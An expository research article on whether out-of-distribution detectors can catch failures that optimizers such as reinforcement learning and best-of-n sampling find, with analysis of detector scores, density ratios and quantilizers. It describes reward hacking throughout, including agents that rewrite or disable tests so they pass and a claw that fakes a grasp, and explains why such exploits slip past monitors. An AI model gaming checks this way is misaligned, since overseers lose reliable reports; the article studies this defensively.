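# Optimizer-found failures on inputs that look familiar

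## The case for flagging unfamiliar inputs, and the doubt about it

Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, is a safeguard for systems that learn from data. A monitor compares each new input with the training examples and flags any input that looks too different, so that a person or a cautious default behaviour can take over. This addresses a real weakness of machine learning, because developers can test a system only on the situations they thought to collect, and its behaviour elsewhere is hard to predict. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, called it important to detect situations that the training data did not cover and to respond appropriately.

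Engineers have since taken up the idea for machines whose failures can hurt people. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews techniques for road vehicles, medical robots, autopilots and other such machines. One of its examples is a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Contrast and brightness change, and a detector can register this before anyone knows whether the model still works well.

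Flagging unfamiliar inputs helps only to the extent that dangerous inputs are also unfamiliar. That seems a reasonable assumption for changes in weather and lighting, but a less reliable one when a process is searching for whatever scores best.

### Distributions, optimizers and proxies

The *training distribution* is the probability of each input appearing in training. For a European traffic-sign detector, speed limit signs have a high probability and some obscure warning sign has a tiny one. The *support* of the distribution is the set of inputs with nonzero probability. The obscure warning sign is therefore inside the support even though it is rare, while a Chinese sign is outside it if the European data contained none.

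An *optimizer* is any process that searches among options and keeps those that score highest. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and does more of whatever earned reward, is an optimizer. So is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and a scoring program keeps the highest-scoring one.

Designers can seldom score exactly what they want, so they score something close to it, called the *proxy reward*. In the dungeon game NetHack, the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for it learns nothing, so researchers commonly reward the game score instead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes a 2021 competition in which many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels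 and killed monsters over and over.

That is *reward hacking*, raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve what the designers want, or that damage it. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed in which a model solves arithmetic puzzles by writing code, defines it as a proxy reward of 1 with a true reward of 0. A model can produce this result by rewriting the test file so that the test passes whatever the answer.

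Some hacks look so bizarre that people can notice them without a detector. Dharna and colleagues retell the story of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. They also describe a hack that people mistook for success. People watched clips of a simulated claw and judged which looked more like a successful grasp. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it, and people rewarded it for this.

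*Goal misgeneralization* happens when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, dodging enemies and obstacles as well as before. It seemed to have learned "move right" instead of the intended goal, "get the coin".

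The same thing can happen outside video games. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but the model still learned to pursue the answer's position. Goal misgeneralization differs from reward hacking in that the rewards are accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces one kind of misalignment to a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, and another to a model drawing the wrong general lesson from its training data.

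A novelty detector may miss goal misgeneralization, even though the failure is usually defined as occurring on unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, defines it as competent pursuit of unintended goals on out-of-distribution inputs. But "out-of-distribution" here means only that something about the situation has changed, and in CoinRun the change is the position of one small yellow coin.

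### What a novelty detector takes in and puts out

A novelty detector compares an input with a *reference set* of examples. It computes a number that is larger the less the input resembles those examples, and flags the input if the number exceeds a threshold. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that somebody has to choose both the threshold and the measure of distance, and that an input can be close to the reference examples in raw pixels but far from them in the features a network has learned. No step in this procedure measures harm. The detector has no access to the right answer, and its designers usually have no examples of the failures they fear.

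Two measures of the detector's performance are its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless reference inputs that it flags, and its *recall*, the share of actual failures that it flags. Suppose a delivery robot meets 1,000 harmless reference inputs and 20 inputs on which it fails, and the detector flags 50 of the harmless inputs and 12 of the failures. Its false positive rate is 5 percent and its recall is 60 percent. Lowering the threshold can raise either number but can't reduce it. Although the false positive rate in this example is only 5 percent, 50 of the 62 flags are false alarms, which matters if a person has to check each one.

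### Plaut's argument

The most direct case for flagging unfamiliar inputs comes from Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda written at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Plaut writes that a system hopefully did nothing bad in training, since otherwise it is hard to see why anyone deployed it. If it does something bad afterwards, the likely cause is some difference between training and deployment. Plaut calls this argument simplified, and it is probabilistic, but he supports it with real cases. Neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Investigators found that a self-driving car and a pedestrian collided partly because the car could not identify a person crossing outside a crosswalk.

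Plaut thinks more training does not solve the problem, because after some changes the training data no longer determine the right action. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface that held only mugs and ingredients. In deployment, there is a vase in the way. Breaking it might be bad, neutral or even good, and the training data fit all three equally well. Plaut concludes that an agent should recognise when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, and then act cautiously or ask for help. He and his collaborators have tested this approach in experiments and supported it with a theorem. He does not propose it as a way to catch a misaligned system after deployment, and he concedes that such a system would probably misreport its own uncertainty.

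He also says the argument does not cover failures that a change in the inputs doesn't explain. Developers may have seen a problem in training and judged it acceptable, or simply not fixed it. They may have missed it because it was rare or because they tested too little. Harm can also come from the interaction of several agents, including people, even when each behaves safely on its own.

In a forum post, *My understanding of the alignment problem*, Daniel Dewey reaches a similar division by different reasoning. He argues that when a deployed model misbehaves, usually either it behaved that way in training and nobody noticed that the behavior was bad, or it wasn't trained on a similar enough situation. Plaut's list gives less prominence to the first possibility, which the claw illustrates. Its trick was neither rare nor tolerated, but the people judging it misread what they saw on the screen.

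A commenter whom Dewey addresses as Richard was unconvinced. He objected that, on this definition, any catastrophic misbehaviour is a distribution shift because the agent caused no catastrophes in training, and that everything in the real world shifts all the time, so the concept doesn't narrow much down. In reply to an earlier version of the complaint, Dewey said that the two categories still cover a large part of the ways in which current training could go wrong, which may well be true. But the objection does identify the weak point in the argument for detection. It is easy to establish that something must have differed, but a detector can catch the difference only if it appears in the features being compared and stands out from the harmless differences that turn up every day.

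### What an optimizer changes

Plaut's exception for rare problems seems minor when inputs arrive more or less at random, because a failure on one input in a million then seldom comes up. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of foundational problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, illustrates this with a large heap of apples that contains a single rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who optimizes over the heap as hard as possible may end up selecting only bad apples.

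An optimizer selects inputs for their score, so the failures it finds need not be unusual in any other way. If the measure wrongly gives a high score to a bad input that looks ordinary, the search will return to that input every time. A failure that was already possible but very rare under random picking can then become the normal outcome.

The doubt is about whether novelty detection is guaranteed to work, and detection may well still work in practice. *Embedded Agency* describes several ways that optimizing a proxy can go wrong, and a detector is well suited to one of them. In the extremal case, optimization pushes the system out of the range where the proxy and the goal went together, into regions that behave quite differently, so the failures do occur on unfamiliar inputs. In the regressional case, the proxy is merely an imperfect guide, as when a basketball team picks players by height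 alone. The players will be worse than the general trend between height and ability predicts, though all of their heights may be within the usual range. Hard optimization can produce both effects, so its failures may or may not look unfamiliar.

Detection also has a theoretical limit. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) treats detection as telling a familiar distribution apart from a novel one, and notes that in the most general setting no detector can do this without error if the two distributions' supports overlap. If an optimizer chooses only inputs that the training distribution already contains, all of its choices fall in that overlap.

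### Four cases

Whether an input is familiar and whether the system fails on it are separate questions, and crossing them gives four cases. A perfect novelty detector, one that never errs about familiarity, handles them like this:

| | System behaves safely | System fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | No flag: right | No flag: a missed failure |
| **Novel input** | Flag: a false alarm | Flag: right |

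It gets two of the four right, and better novelty detection will not fix the other two. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes the point formally for classifiers. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct, {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}, where *f* is the model and Ω gives the true answer. Engineers want a monitor that flags inputs outside this scope, whereas the perfect novelty detector flags inputs outside the training distribution. Novelty is therefore a proxy for error.

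Their own example shows how far the two can differ. A network correctly labels 93.7 percent of the ordinary test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and 80.4 percent when the pictures are brightened by a factor of two. Given 1,000 pictures of each kind, a detector that flags all the brightened ones and none of the originals would catch 196 errors, but it would also reject 804 correct answers and miss the 63 errors on ordinary pictures. Its recall would be 196 out of 259, about 76 percent. Its false positive rate would be zero, because the usual measure counts only needless flags within the reference set, and all 804 fall outside it.

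Guérin and colleagues observe that false alarms on novel inputs make a system less available, whereas missed errors on familiar inputs make it less safe. Skill at detecting novel inputs also does not reliably carry over to detecting failures. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect out-of-distribution inputs generally did worse at detecting failures.

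Aviation provides an example of the missed failure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that guidance from the European aviation regulator distinguishes three things to monitor while a system runs: its input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. The paper argues that the last still lacks a monitor. An image can look valid at the pixel level and yield a confident number even though the internal features the model normally relies on are missing. Hodge and colleagues describe a related gap, in which a model never learned a traffic sign because of how its developers set up the training. They class such gaps as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, which stretches the term to cover failures that no comparison with the training images would reveal.

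A failure on a familiar-looking input can arise in at least three ways. A model can have a *high-confidence blind spot*, a whole region of ordinary inputs on which it is wrong with high confidence. An input can also combine features that were each common in training but uncommon together, as when the coin is in the middle of the level in CoinRun. Finally, an optimizer can find an *in-support exploit*, a failure that uses only inputs or outputs already in the training distribution. The NetHack agents did something similar when they accumulated points by killing monsters on levels that every game passes through.

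## What counts as familiar

Whether an input counts as familiar depends on which reference set we compare it with, which representation we use for the comparison, and how much difference we allow. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, uses the model's training set as the standard for what is in distribution. This is clear enough for an image classifier that learned from one collection of pictures. But developers train modern language models in several stages on very different material, so "the training set" could mean the data from any of those stages.

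### One behaviour, several reference sets

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent edits the test so that it passes whatever the code does. (The example and its numbers are invented.) Perhaps 1 in 10,000 code changes submitted by human programmers does anything like this. If reinforcement learning has been rewarding the trick for a while, 3 in 10 of the agent's own runs from late in training might contain it. A detector that flags any behaviour found in fewer than 1 percent of reference examples would flag the edit if those examples were the human changes, but not if they were the agent's late-training runs.

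It is less clear whether the edit is familiar from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. That text probably includes forum posts by programmers complaining about colleagues who make this kind of edit, and perhaps a few projects in which somebody made it. The edit may therefore be inside the support of the pretraining distribution, but it is hard to say how rare it is there.

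None of these is the correct reference set. Human code comes closest to a standard of good behaviour, but agents differ from people in many harmless ways, so a detector that uses it may raise a lot of false alarms. Using recent runs as the reference produces fewer alarms because they contain whatever the agent has learned to do, including the exploit. A team that regularly updates its reference set to reduce alarms could end up counting the exploit as normal.

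Whether an input counts as familiar depends just as much on how it is represented. A line that makes a test pass unconditionally is short, valid code made of common symbols. A list of the files that the agent changed also looks ordinary, because programmers edit tests all the time. The relation between the request and the edit is odd, but a detector can pick that up only if its features encode the relation.

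### Likelihood and perplexity

One way to score an input is to fit a probabilistic model to the reference set and see how probable the model makes the input. For images the model gives a density *p*(*x*), and the detector flags inputs where it is low. For text, the model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and the usual score is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*) )

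Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text *y*, and *x* is the input the model received first, such as an article to summarise. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity measures how predictable the text is to the model, but predictable text can still differ from the reference set.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and tested which scores could tell BBC material from other material. They reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.91 on online stories and casual dialogue. On news from CNN and the Daily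 Mail, its AUROC was 0.424, worse than chance, because the model's summaries of these unfamiliar articles tended to be *more* predictable than its summaries of BBC ones. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that is presumably easy to predict whatever the article was about.

Novel data can look more familiar than the reference data even when the model is exactly right. Zhang and Wischik (2022) give an example in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. The reference data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the novel data follow a much narrower one with the same mean. If the narrow curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, the model's average log density is −0.5 for the reference data and −0.005 for the novel data, plus the same constant. An optimizer that settled on one bland, highly predictable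 kind of output could produce the same pattern.

### Distance between activations

Another approach compares a network's internal activations. Let φ(*x*) be the activations in the last layer before the output. For each class *c*, the designer computes the mean μ꜀ of the training examples' activations, and then a covariance matrix Σ, common to all classes, that describes how activations vary around those means. The score is the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance from the input to any class mean:

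*d*(*x*) = min꜀ (φ(*x*) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μ꜀)

The Σ⁻¹ in the middle adjusts for how much the training data vary in each direction. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score along an axis where the variance is 1, but only 0.09 along an axis where the variance is 100. The score measures how far the network's activations are from those it produced on the training data. Ren and colleagues applied a version of it to their model's summaries, and it reached 0.944 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where perplexity had failed.

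How well this works depends heavily on the network. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images passed, and then measured how many novel images also passed. For two image classifiers with similar accuracy, 58.2 percent of novel images passed with one and 31.3 percent with the other. The formula treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread, but in the worse network the overall size of the activations varied far too much for that. Images that produced small activations got low scores whether or not they were novel. This helps explain why even a plain black picture often gets through. Rescaling every set of activations to the same length before computing the distance improved detection consistently across 44 models.

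### Output confidence

The simplest score uses only the model's output. A classifier assigns a probability to each of its labels, and the detector flags the input if the largest probability is low. Some versions instead use the largest *logit*, the raw score that the classifier converts to a probability. Both scores measure how strongly the model favours one of its labels. But a model can spread its probability across several labels for an ordinary photograph of a desk and a chair, and can assign a high probability to one label for a kind of object that was not in its training data.

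In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that the largest-logit score mainly reflects the absence of familiar features and hardly reflects the presence of new ones. They trained a network on six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10. Pictures from those six categories strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for pictures from the other four. They point out that a picture containing both a familiar object and a strange one should therefore pass as familiar, because the familiar object alone activates all the usual features. By the same logic, an agent's run that contains a competent bug fix and one disabled test might look entirely familiar.

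### The wrong questions

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that small changes can't fix these scores. A detector is supposed to establish whether an input came from a different distribution. Distance between activations measures how unusually the network represents the input, and confidence measures how strongly the network favors one label over the others. Unusual representations and low confidence often coincide with novelty, but not always.

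Li and colleagues describe two ways activation-based methods fail. In one, the network never learned the features that separate novel inputs from familiar ones, because its training task didn't require them. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 categories (airplanes, cats and trucks) until it was 95 percent accurate, and then showed it dogs. The network could separate cats from trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, so its activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training categories with an AUROC of 0.537.

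In the other, the network has learned the useful features, but the distance also counts many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues used examples of the novel images to find the directions that best separated them from the familiar ones. Keeping only those directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks. But directions that helped detect one kind of novel image made detection of other kinds worse, so a designer has to know what kind of novelty to expect before choosing them. A designer worried about exploits that an optimizer has yet to find usually doesn't know this.

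Li and colleagues call some of the error irreducible, which seems a little too strong. They estimated the best achievable performance by training a linear classifier on the activations of both kinds of image, so a nonlinear method, or one that used earlier layers, might do better. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) found that small weights in a classifier's final layer suppress features that would help to tell known from unknown categories, and that combining the features from before and after those weights are applied improved detection. Li and colleagues accept that larger networks and broader pretraining help, but in the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, indistinguishable features still accounted for more than 5 percentage points of error on a difficult set of images.

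### Why likelihood is not neutral

Density doesn't depend on which features a classifier happened to learn, but it does depend on the coordinates that describe the data. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides spread evenly between 0 and 2 centimetres. If the cubes are described by side length, they all have the same probability density, 0.5. If they are described by volume, a cube with a side of 0.5 centimetres has a density of about 0.67, and one with a side of 2 centimetres has a density of about 0.04. A detector that flags low density would therefore single out the big cubes only when they are described by volume.

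The general rule is the change-of-variables formula. If *z* = *f*(*x*) is a new, reversible description of the same data, then

*p*_Z(*f*(*x*)) = *p*_X(*x*) / |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

The denominator measures how much *f* stretches the space around *x*. Stretching lowers the density, and squeezing raises it.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that, under mild conditions, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates can make the densities at points match practically any assignment of positive scores. Even if the overall distribution must stay the same, such as a standard bell curve, a change of coordinates in two or more dimensions can swap the densities of a typical point and an outlier.

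Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in ordinary pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels in an image are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. People would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. The near-black pixels are about a thousand times as common as the white ones, but they are spread over a thousand times as much colour space, so the two have the same density. A detector that flags low-density inputs would flag only the dark grey pixels, even with a perfect model of the density. They concede that people rarely choose coordinates to defeat a detector, but cameras and image processing transform the data in ways nobody designed with anomalies in mind.

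The proof does not carry over directly to text, because a sequence of tokens has a probability instead of a density, and renaming the sequences doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh note that choosing how to divide text into tokens, or which texts to treat as the same, introduces a similar arbitrariness. For example, the coding agent could disable a test in thousands of ways, each improbable as an exact string, even if disabling tests is one of the most common things it does.

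Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead blame the practical failures of likelihood on models that estimate the distribution badly. Le Lan and Dinh don't share Zhang and colleagues' assumption that novel and familiar data never overlap, and they trace the disagreement to it. That assumption may be reasonable for photographs and house numbers, but it rules out an optimizer that picks its inputs from the training distribution. Both groups agree that detection needs some prior assumption about the anomalies, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can be guaranteed to beat chance without one.

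One way to make the assumption explicit is to divide the density under the reference set by the density under a background distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. Zhang and Wischik consider this the principled score because, by a classical theorem, a test based on the ratio between the familiar and the novel distribution misses the fewest novel cases for a given rate of false alarms. But someone has to supply the novel distribution, or a guess at it. Ren and colleagues used general web text as their background. When they subtracted an article's distance to that background from its distance to the BBC articles, AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles rose from 0.651 to 0.828. For the coding agent, comparing two reference sets is more informative than using either alone, because disabling a test is unremarkable in the late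 training runs but 3,000 times as common there as in human code.

### Watanabe's theorem

Similarity also depends on representation, even without probability theory, as shown by a result Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969, now known as the ugly duckling theorem. Given two swans and a duckling, there are eight possible categories, where a category is any choice of some, all or none of the birds. Any two of the birds agree on four of these categories, meaning both are in or both are out, so by this count the duckling is as similar to a swan as the swans are to each other. More generally, *n* objects have 2ⁿ categories, and any two objects agree on exactly half of them.

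Nobody gives all categories equal weight. "Has white feathers" seems to matter more than "is either the left-hand swan or the duckling". The theorem shows that this preference must come from something other than the list of categories. It doesn't show that all preferences are equally good, and a detector built on a sensible one may work very well.

### When learned features track what matters

A trained network weights features, and the weights reflect what was useful for its training task. This is the best reply to the worries above, and several studies indicate when it holds.

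A detector works better if the training task required distinctions as fine as those it needs. In *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Sun and Li (2024) compared networks trained with and without category labels. In their illustration, a network that has to tell Ragdoll cats from Sphynx cats learns features that also set apart a third breed, the Scottish Fold, whereas a dog stands out even without labels. In one set of experiments, labels improved AUROC by 12.3 percent for novel images close to the familiar ones and by 6.06 percent for distant ones. The network that confused dogs with cats also had labels, but they were too coarse to require the relevant distinction.

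Variety in training helps too. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on ten categories of picture and then on the same ten plus 80 others. With the largest-logit score, AUROC for spotting ten categories absent from both rounds rose from 0.757 to 0.886. The Mahalanobis score reached only 0.588 after the broader training, so better features have limited benefit if the score weights them badly. But designers may be able to choose a suitable score in advance. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used eight measurements of how an image classifier's activations were arranged to predict which scores would do well on it, without any novel examples for that classifier. When they carried the predictions over to another network design, the shortlists cut the shortfall from the best available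 score by 55 to 80 percent, compared with always using the strongest single score.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* proves that learning to detect novel inputs can be impossible even when they never coincide with familiar ones, because the two may lie arbitrarily close together. If a fixed minimum distance separates them, a detector trained only on familiar examples can learn to tell them apart. A well-trained network's activations often have such a gap between photographs of different subjects. But a disabled test and a legitimately corrected one may differ by a single line, and two CoinRun levels may differ only in the coin's position. Whether the activations have a gap between such similar inputs depends on whether anything in training required the network to tell them apart.

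## How selection finds failures without leaving the training distribution

Best-of-*n* sampling isolates the effect of selection because it doesn't change the model. The *base policy*, the model before any optimization against a reward, generates *n* drafts, and the sampler keeps the highest-scoring one. Every draft kept this way comes from the base policy and so lies within its support. Selection changes only how often each output appears, and a short calculation shows by how much.

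### How far the picks can drift

Let *F* be an output's score quantile, the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher. Assume for now that no two outputs tie. The pick has a quantile of *F* or less only if all *n* drafts do, which happens with probability *F*ⁿ. For a single draft the probability is just *F*. Comparing how fast the two probabilities grow as *F* increases gives the *density ratio*, which is how many times likelier an output is after selection than under the base policy:

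density ratio = *n* · *F*ⁿ⁻¹

The ratio reaches its maximum, *n*, at the top score, where *F* = 1. With 16 drafts, the best-scoring outputs become 16 times as common, outputs below about the 83rd percentile become rarer, and a median output becomes about 2,000 times rarer.

Real outputs are discrete, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the probability of picking a given output is exactly *F*ⁿ − (*F*⁻)ⁿ. Here *F*⁻ is the share of base outputs that score strictly lower, and *F* is that share plus the output's own base probability. The difference between the *n*th powers is at most *n* times the difference between *F* and *F*⁻, so selection still makes an output at most *n* times as likely as it was under the base model.

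The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the picks. The average of ln *F* over the picks is −1/*n*, which gives

divergence = ln *n* + (*n* − 1)(−1/*n*) = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is 1.84 nats for sixteen drafts and 5.91 for a thousand, so it grows slowly even when *n* grows fast.

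Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had long quoted as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Suppose the base policy outputs "heads" or "tails" with equal probability and the scoring program scores heads higher. A large *n* then yields heads almost every time. The true divergence can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that *n* drafts are unlikely to include a repeat, as is normal for long texts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a family of divergences that can give more weight to the largest density ratios. At the extreme of that family, the bound becomes ln *n*, the logarithm of the cap.

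### Rare failures become common ones

Best-of-n can make an output at most *n* times as likely, which changes little for an output that was already common but can make a rare failure common. Suppose 0.1 percent of the base policy's outputs are failures, and the scoring program wrongly ranks them above everything else. Best-of-n then returns a failure whenever at least one of the drafts is a failure, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 1.6 percent for 16 drafts, 9.5 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000. Selection makes these failures more frequent without changing their text, so any that looked ordinary when they were rare still do.

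Selection makes a failure rarer if the scoring program ranks it low enough, which is why best-of-n is useful. Only failures that the program overrates become more common.

Checking the scoring program on typical outputs gives little warning of these failures. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the failures score 1 when they should score 0, and every other score is right. The average error is 0.001 over the base policy's outputs, but 0.63 over outputs chosen as the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts. A selection rule whose density ratio never exceeds *R* can multiply the average error by up to *R*. A low error in training therefore guarantees good results after optimization only if the error is small compared with 1/*R*.

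Testing the base policy may not help either. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that when catastrophic behaviour is rare enough, it is impractical for testers to sample until they find one example, and that users may later search with more resources than the testers had. If one base output in 100,000 is an overrated failure, a tester who reads 1,000 outputs has a 99 percent chance of seeing none. A service that answers a million requests with the highest-rated of 16 drafts would return about 160 of these failures.

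The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate such probabilities without finding an example, by studying the model's internal structure. If a catastrophe required 20 independent features to be active together, and each was active on one input in a hundred, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. In the experiments the document describes, the center's methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, a simpler statistical technique.

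### How many picks a detector can flag

Now add a novelty detector whose reference set is the base policy's own outputs, with a threshold that flags a share α of them. A pick can carry a flag only if at least one of the *n* drafts did, so the probability of a flagged pick is at most

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

| Drafts (*n*) | Largest density ratio | Divergence, in nats | Most picks flagged, α = 1% | Most picks flagged, α = 0.1% |
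|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 1.84 | 14.9% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.62 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | almost 100% | 63.2% |

When each pick is the best of 16 drafts and α is 1 percent, at least 85 percent of picks go unflagged, no matter how the detector measures novelty. The share falls to about 85 percent only if flagged drafts always outscore the others.

The formula limits the share of picks a detector can flag, but not its recall on failures. In the 1,000-draft example, 63 percent of the picks are failures. A detector that flagged exactly the failing 0.1 percent of base outputs would catch every failure and stay within its limit of 63.2 percent. A detector whose novelty score was unrelated to both failure and the proxy reward would flag 0.1 percent of the picks and 0.1 percent of the failures, so its recall would equal α.

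The limit restricts recall when failures outnumber the possible flags. Suppose 5 percent of base outputs are overrated failures. The best of 16 drafts is then a failure 56 percent of the time, but a detector with α at 1 percent can flag at most 14.9 percent of the picks, so it can catch at most about 27 percent of the failures.

Real detectors' flags are probably related to failure, but imperfectly. Suppose a detector flags 1 percent of base outputs but 20 percent of the failures, because failures look somewhat odd on average. If oddness has no further connection to the score, recall stays at 20 percent after selection, but the number of missed failures rises from an average of 0.8 per thousand outputs from the base policy to about 506 per thousand picks from the 1,000-draft procedure.

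### Many outputs together

A shift that no single output reveals can be obvious in a batch. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) interpret the divergence as the expected amount of evidence that the optimized policy, rather than the base policy, produced what an observer sees. For the best of 16 drafts, one pick supplies 1.84 nats on average, which is weak evidence that multiplies the odds by about 6. Ten picks supply 18.4 nats, which multiplies the odds by roughly 90 million.

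The calculation applies to an observer who knows each output's score quantile and uses it in the best possible way, but simply counting the scores above the base policy's 90th percentile works almost as well. The base policy exceeds that threshold 10 percent of the time, while the best of 16 drafts exceeds it 81 percent of the time. Among 20 outputs, an observer would expect two such scores from the base policy and about 16 from selection. The base policy has less than a one in a trillion chance of producing 16 or more.

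A successful optimizer also produces high scores, and the developers already knew they had selected for score. A batch test is more informative when it counts something that selection was not supposed to change, such as the share of a coding agent's runs that edit a test. Novelty flags can also be counted this way. Suppose selection doubles the flag rate from 1 to 2 percent. If the picks are checked one at a time, 98 percent still pass. But a batch of 10,000 would contain about 200 flags, compared with 100 under the base policy, give or take about 10 from random variation.

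Even then, the test doesn't identify which outputs failed, and the system has already delivered them by the time the batch is complete. If the novelty score is unrelated to what selection favours, the flag rate stays at 1 percent and a larger batch won't help.

### Limiting selection instead of detecting failures

Capping the density ratio can itself be a safeguard. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share *q*, rather than always taking the best one. The actions come from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent. Actions in the top share become 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution, and the rest are never chosen, apart from an adjustment for an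 action that straddles the boundary.

The guarantee follows directly. Let *c*(*a*) be the cost of action *a*, where costs are never negative, and let *D* and *Q* be its probabilities under the base distribution and the quantilizer. Since *Q*(*a*) is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*,

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times the base distribution's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, states that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If a typical human trader's actions crashed the market once in a billion times, a 0.01-quantilizer's actions would crash it at most once in ten million. Best-of-n has the same bound, with *n* in place of 1/*q*.

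This guarantee has an advantage over detection because nobody has to know the cost function or recognise the cost, so it holds for failures that look ordinary as well as those that look strange. The forum post *Another view of quantilizers* connects the guarantee to errors in the proxy. Suppose a developer knows only that the proxy does not overestimate the true objective by much on average over the base distribution. The proxy could still enormously overestimate an action that is very rare under that distribution, with little effect on that average. If the true objective is as unfavourable as this knowledge allows, the best policy is a quantilizer or, in some cases, doing nothing.

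A quantilizer's guarantee is only as good as its base distribution, and it weakens when the agent acts repeatedly. An agent that makes ten choices in a row with *q* = 0.1 can make some sequences 10¹⁰ times as likely as the base distribution would. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A later post, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, extends quantilization to repeated choices by assuming a kind of independence between costs, and gives an efficient algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that sometimes observe a false reward. It finds that a quantilizing agent may get much less observed reward than an ordinary reinforcement learner but often earn more true reward.

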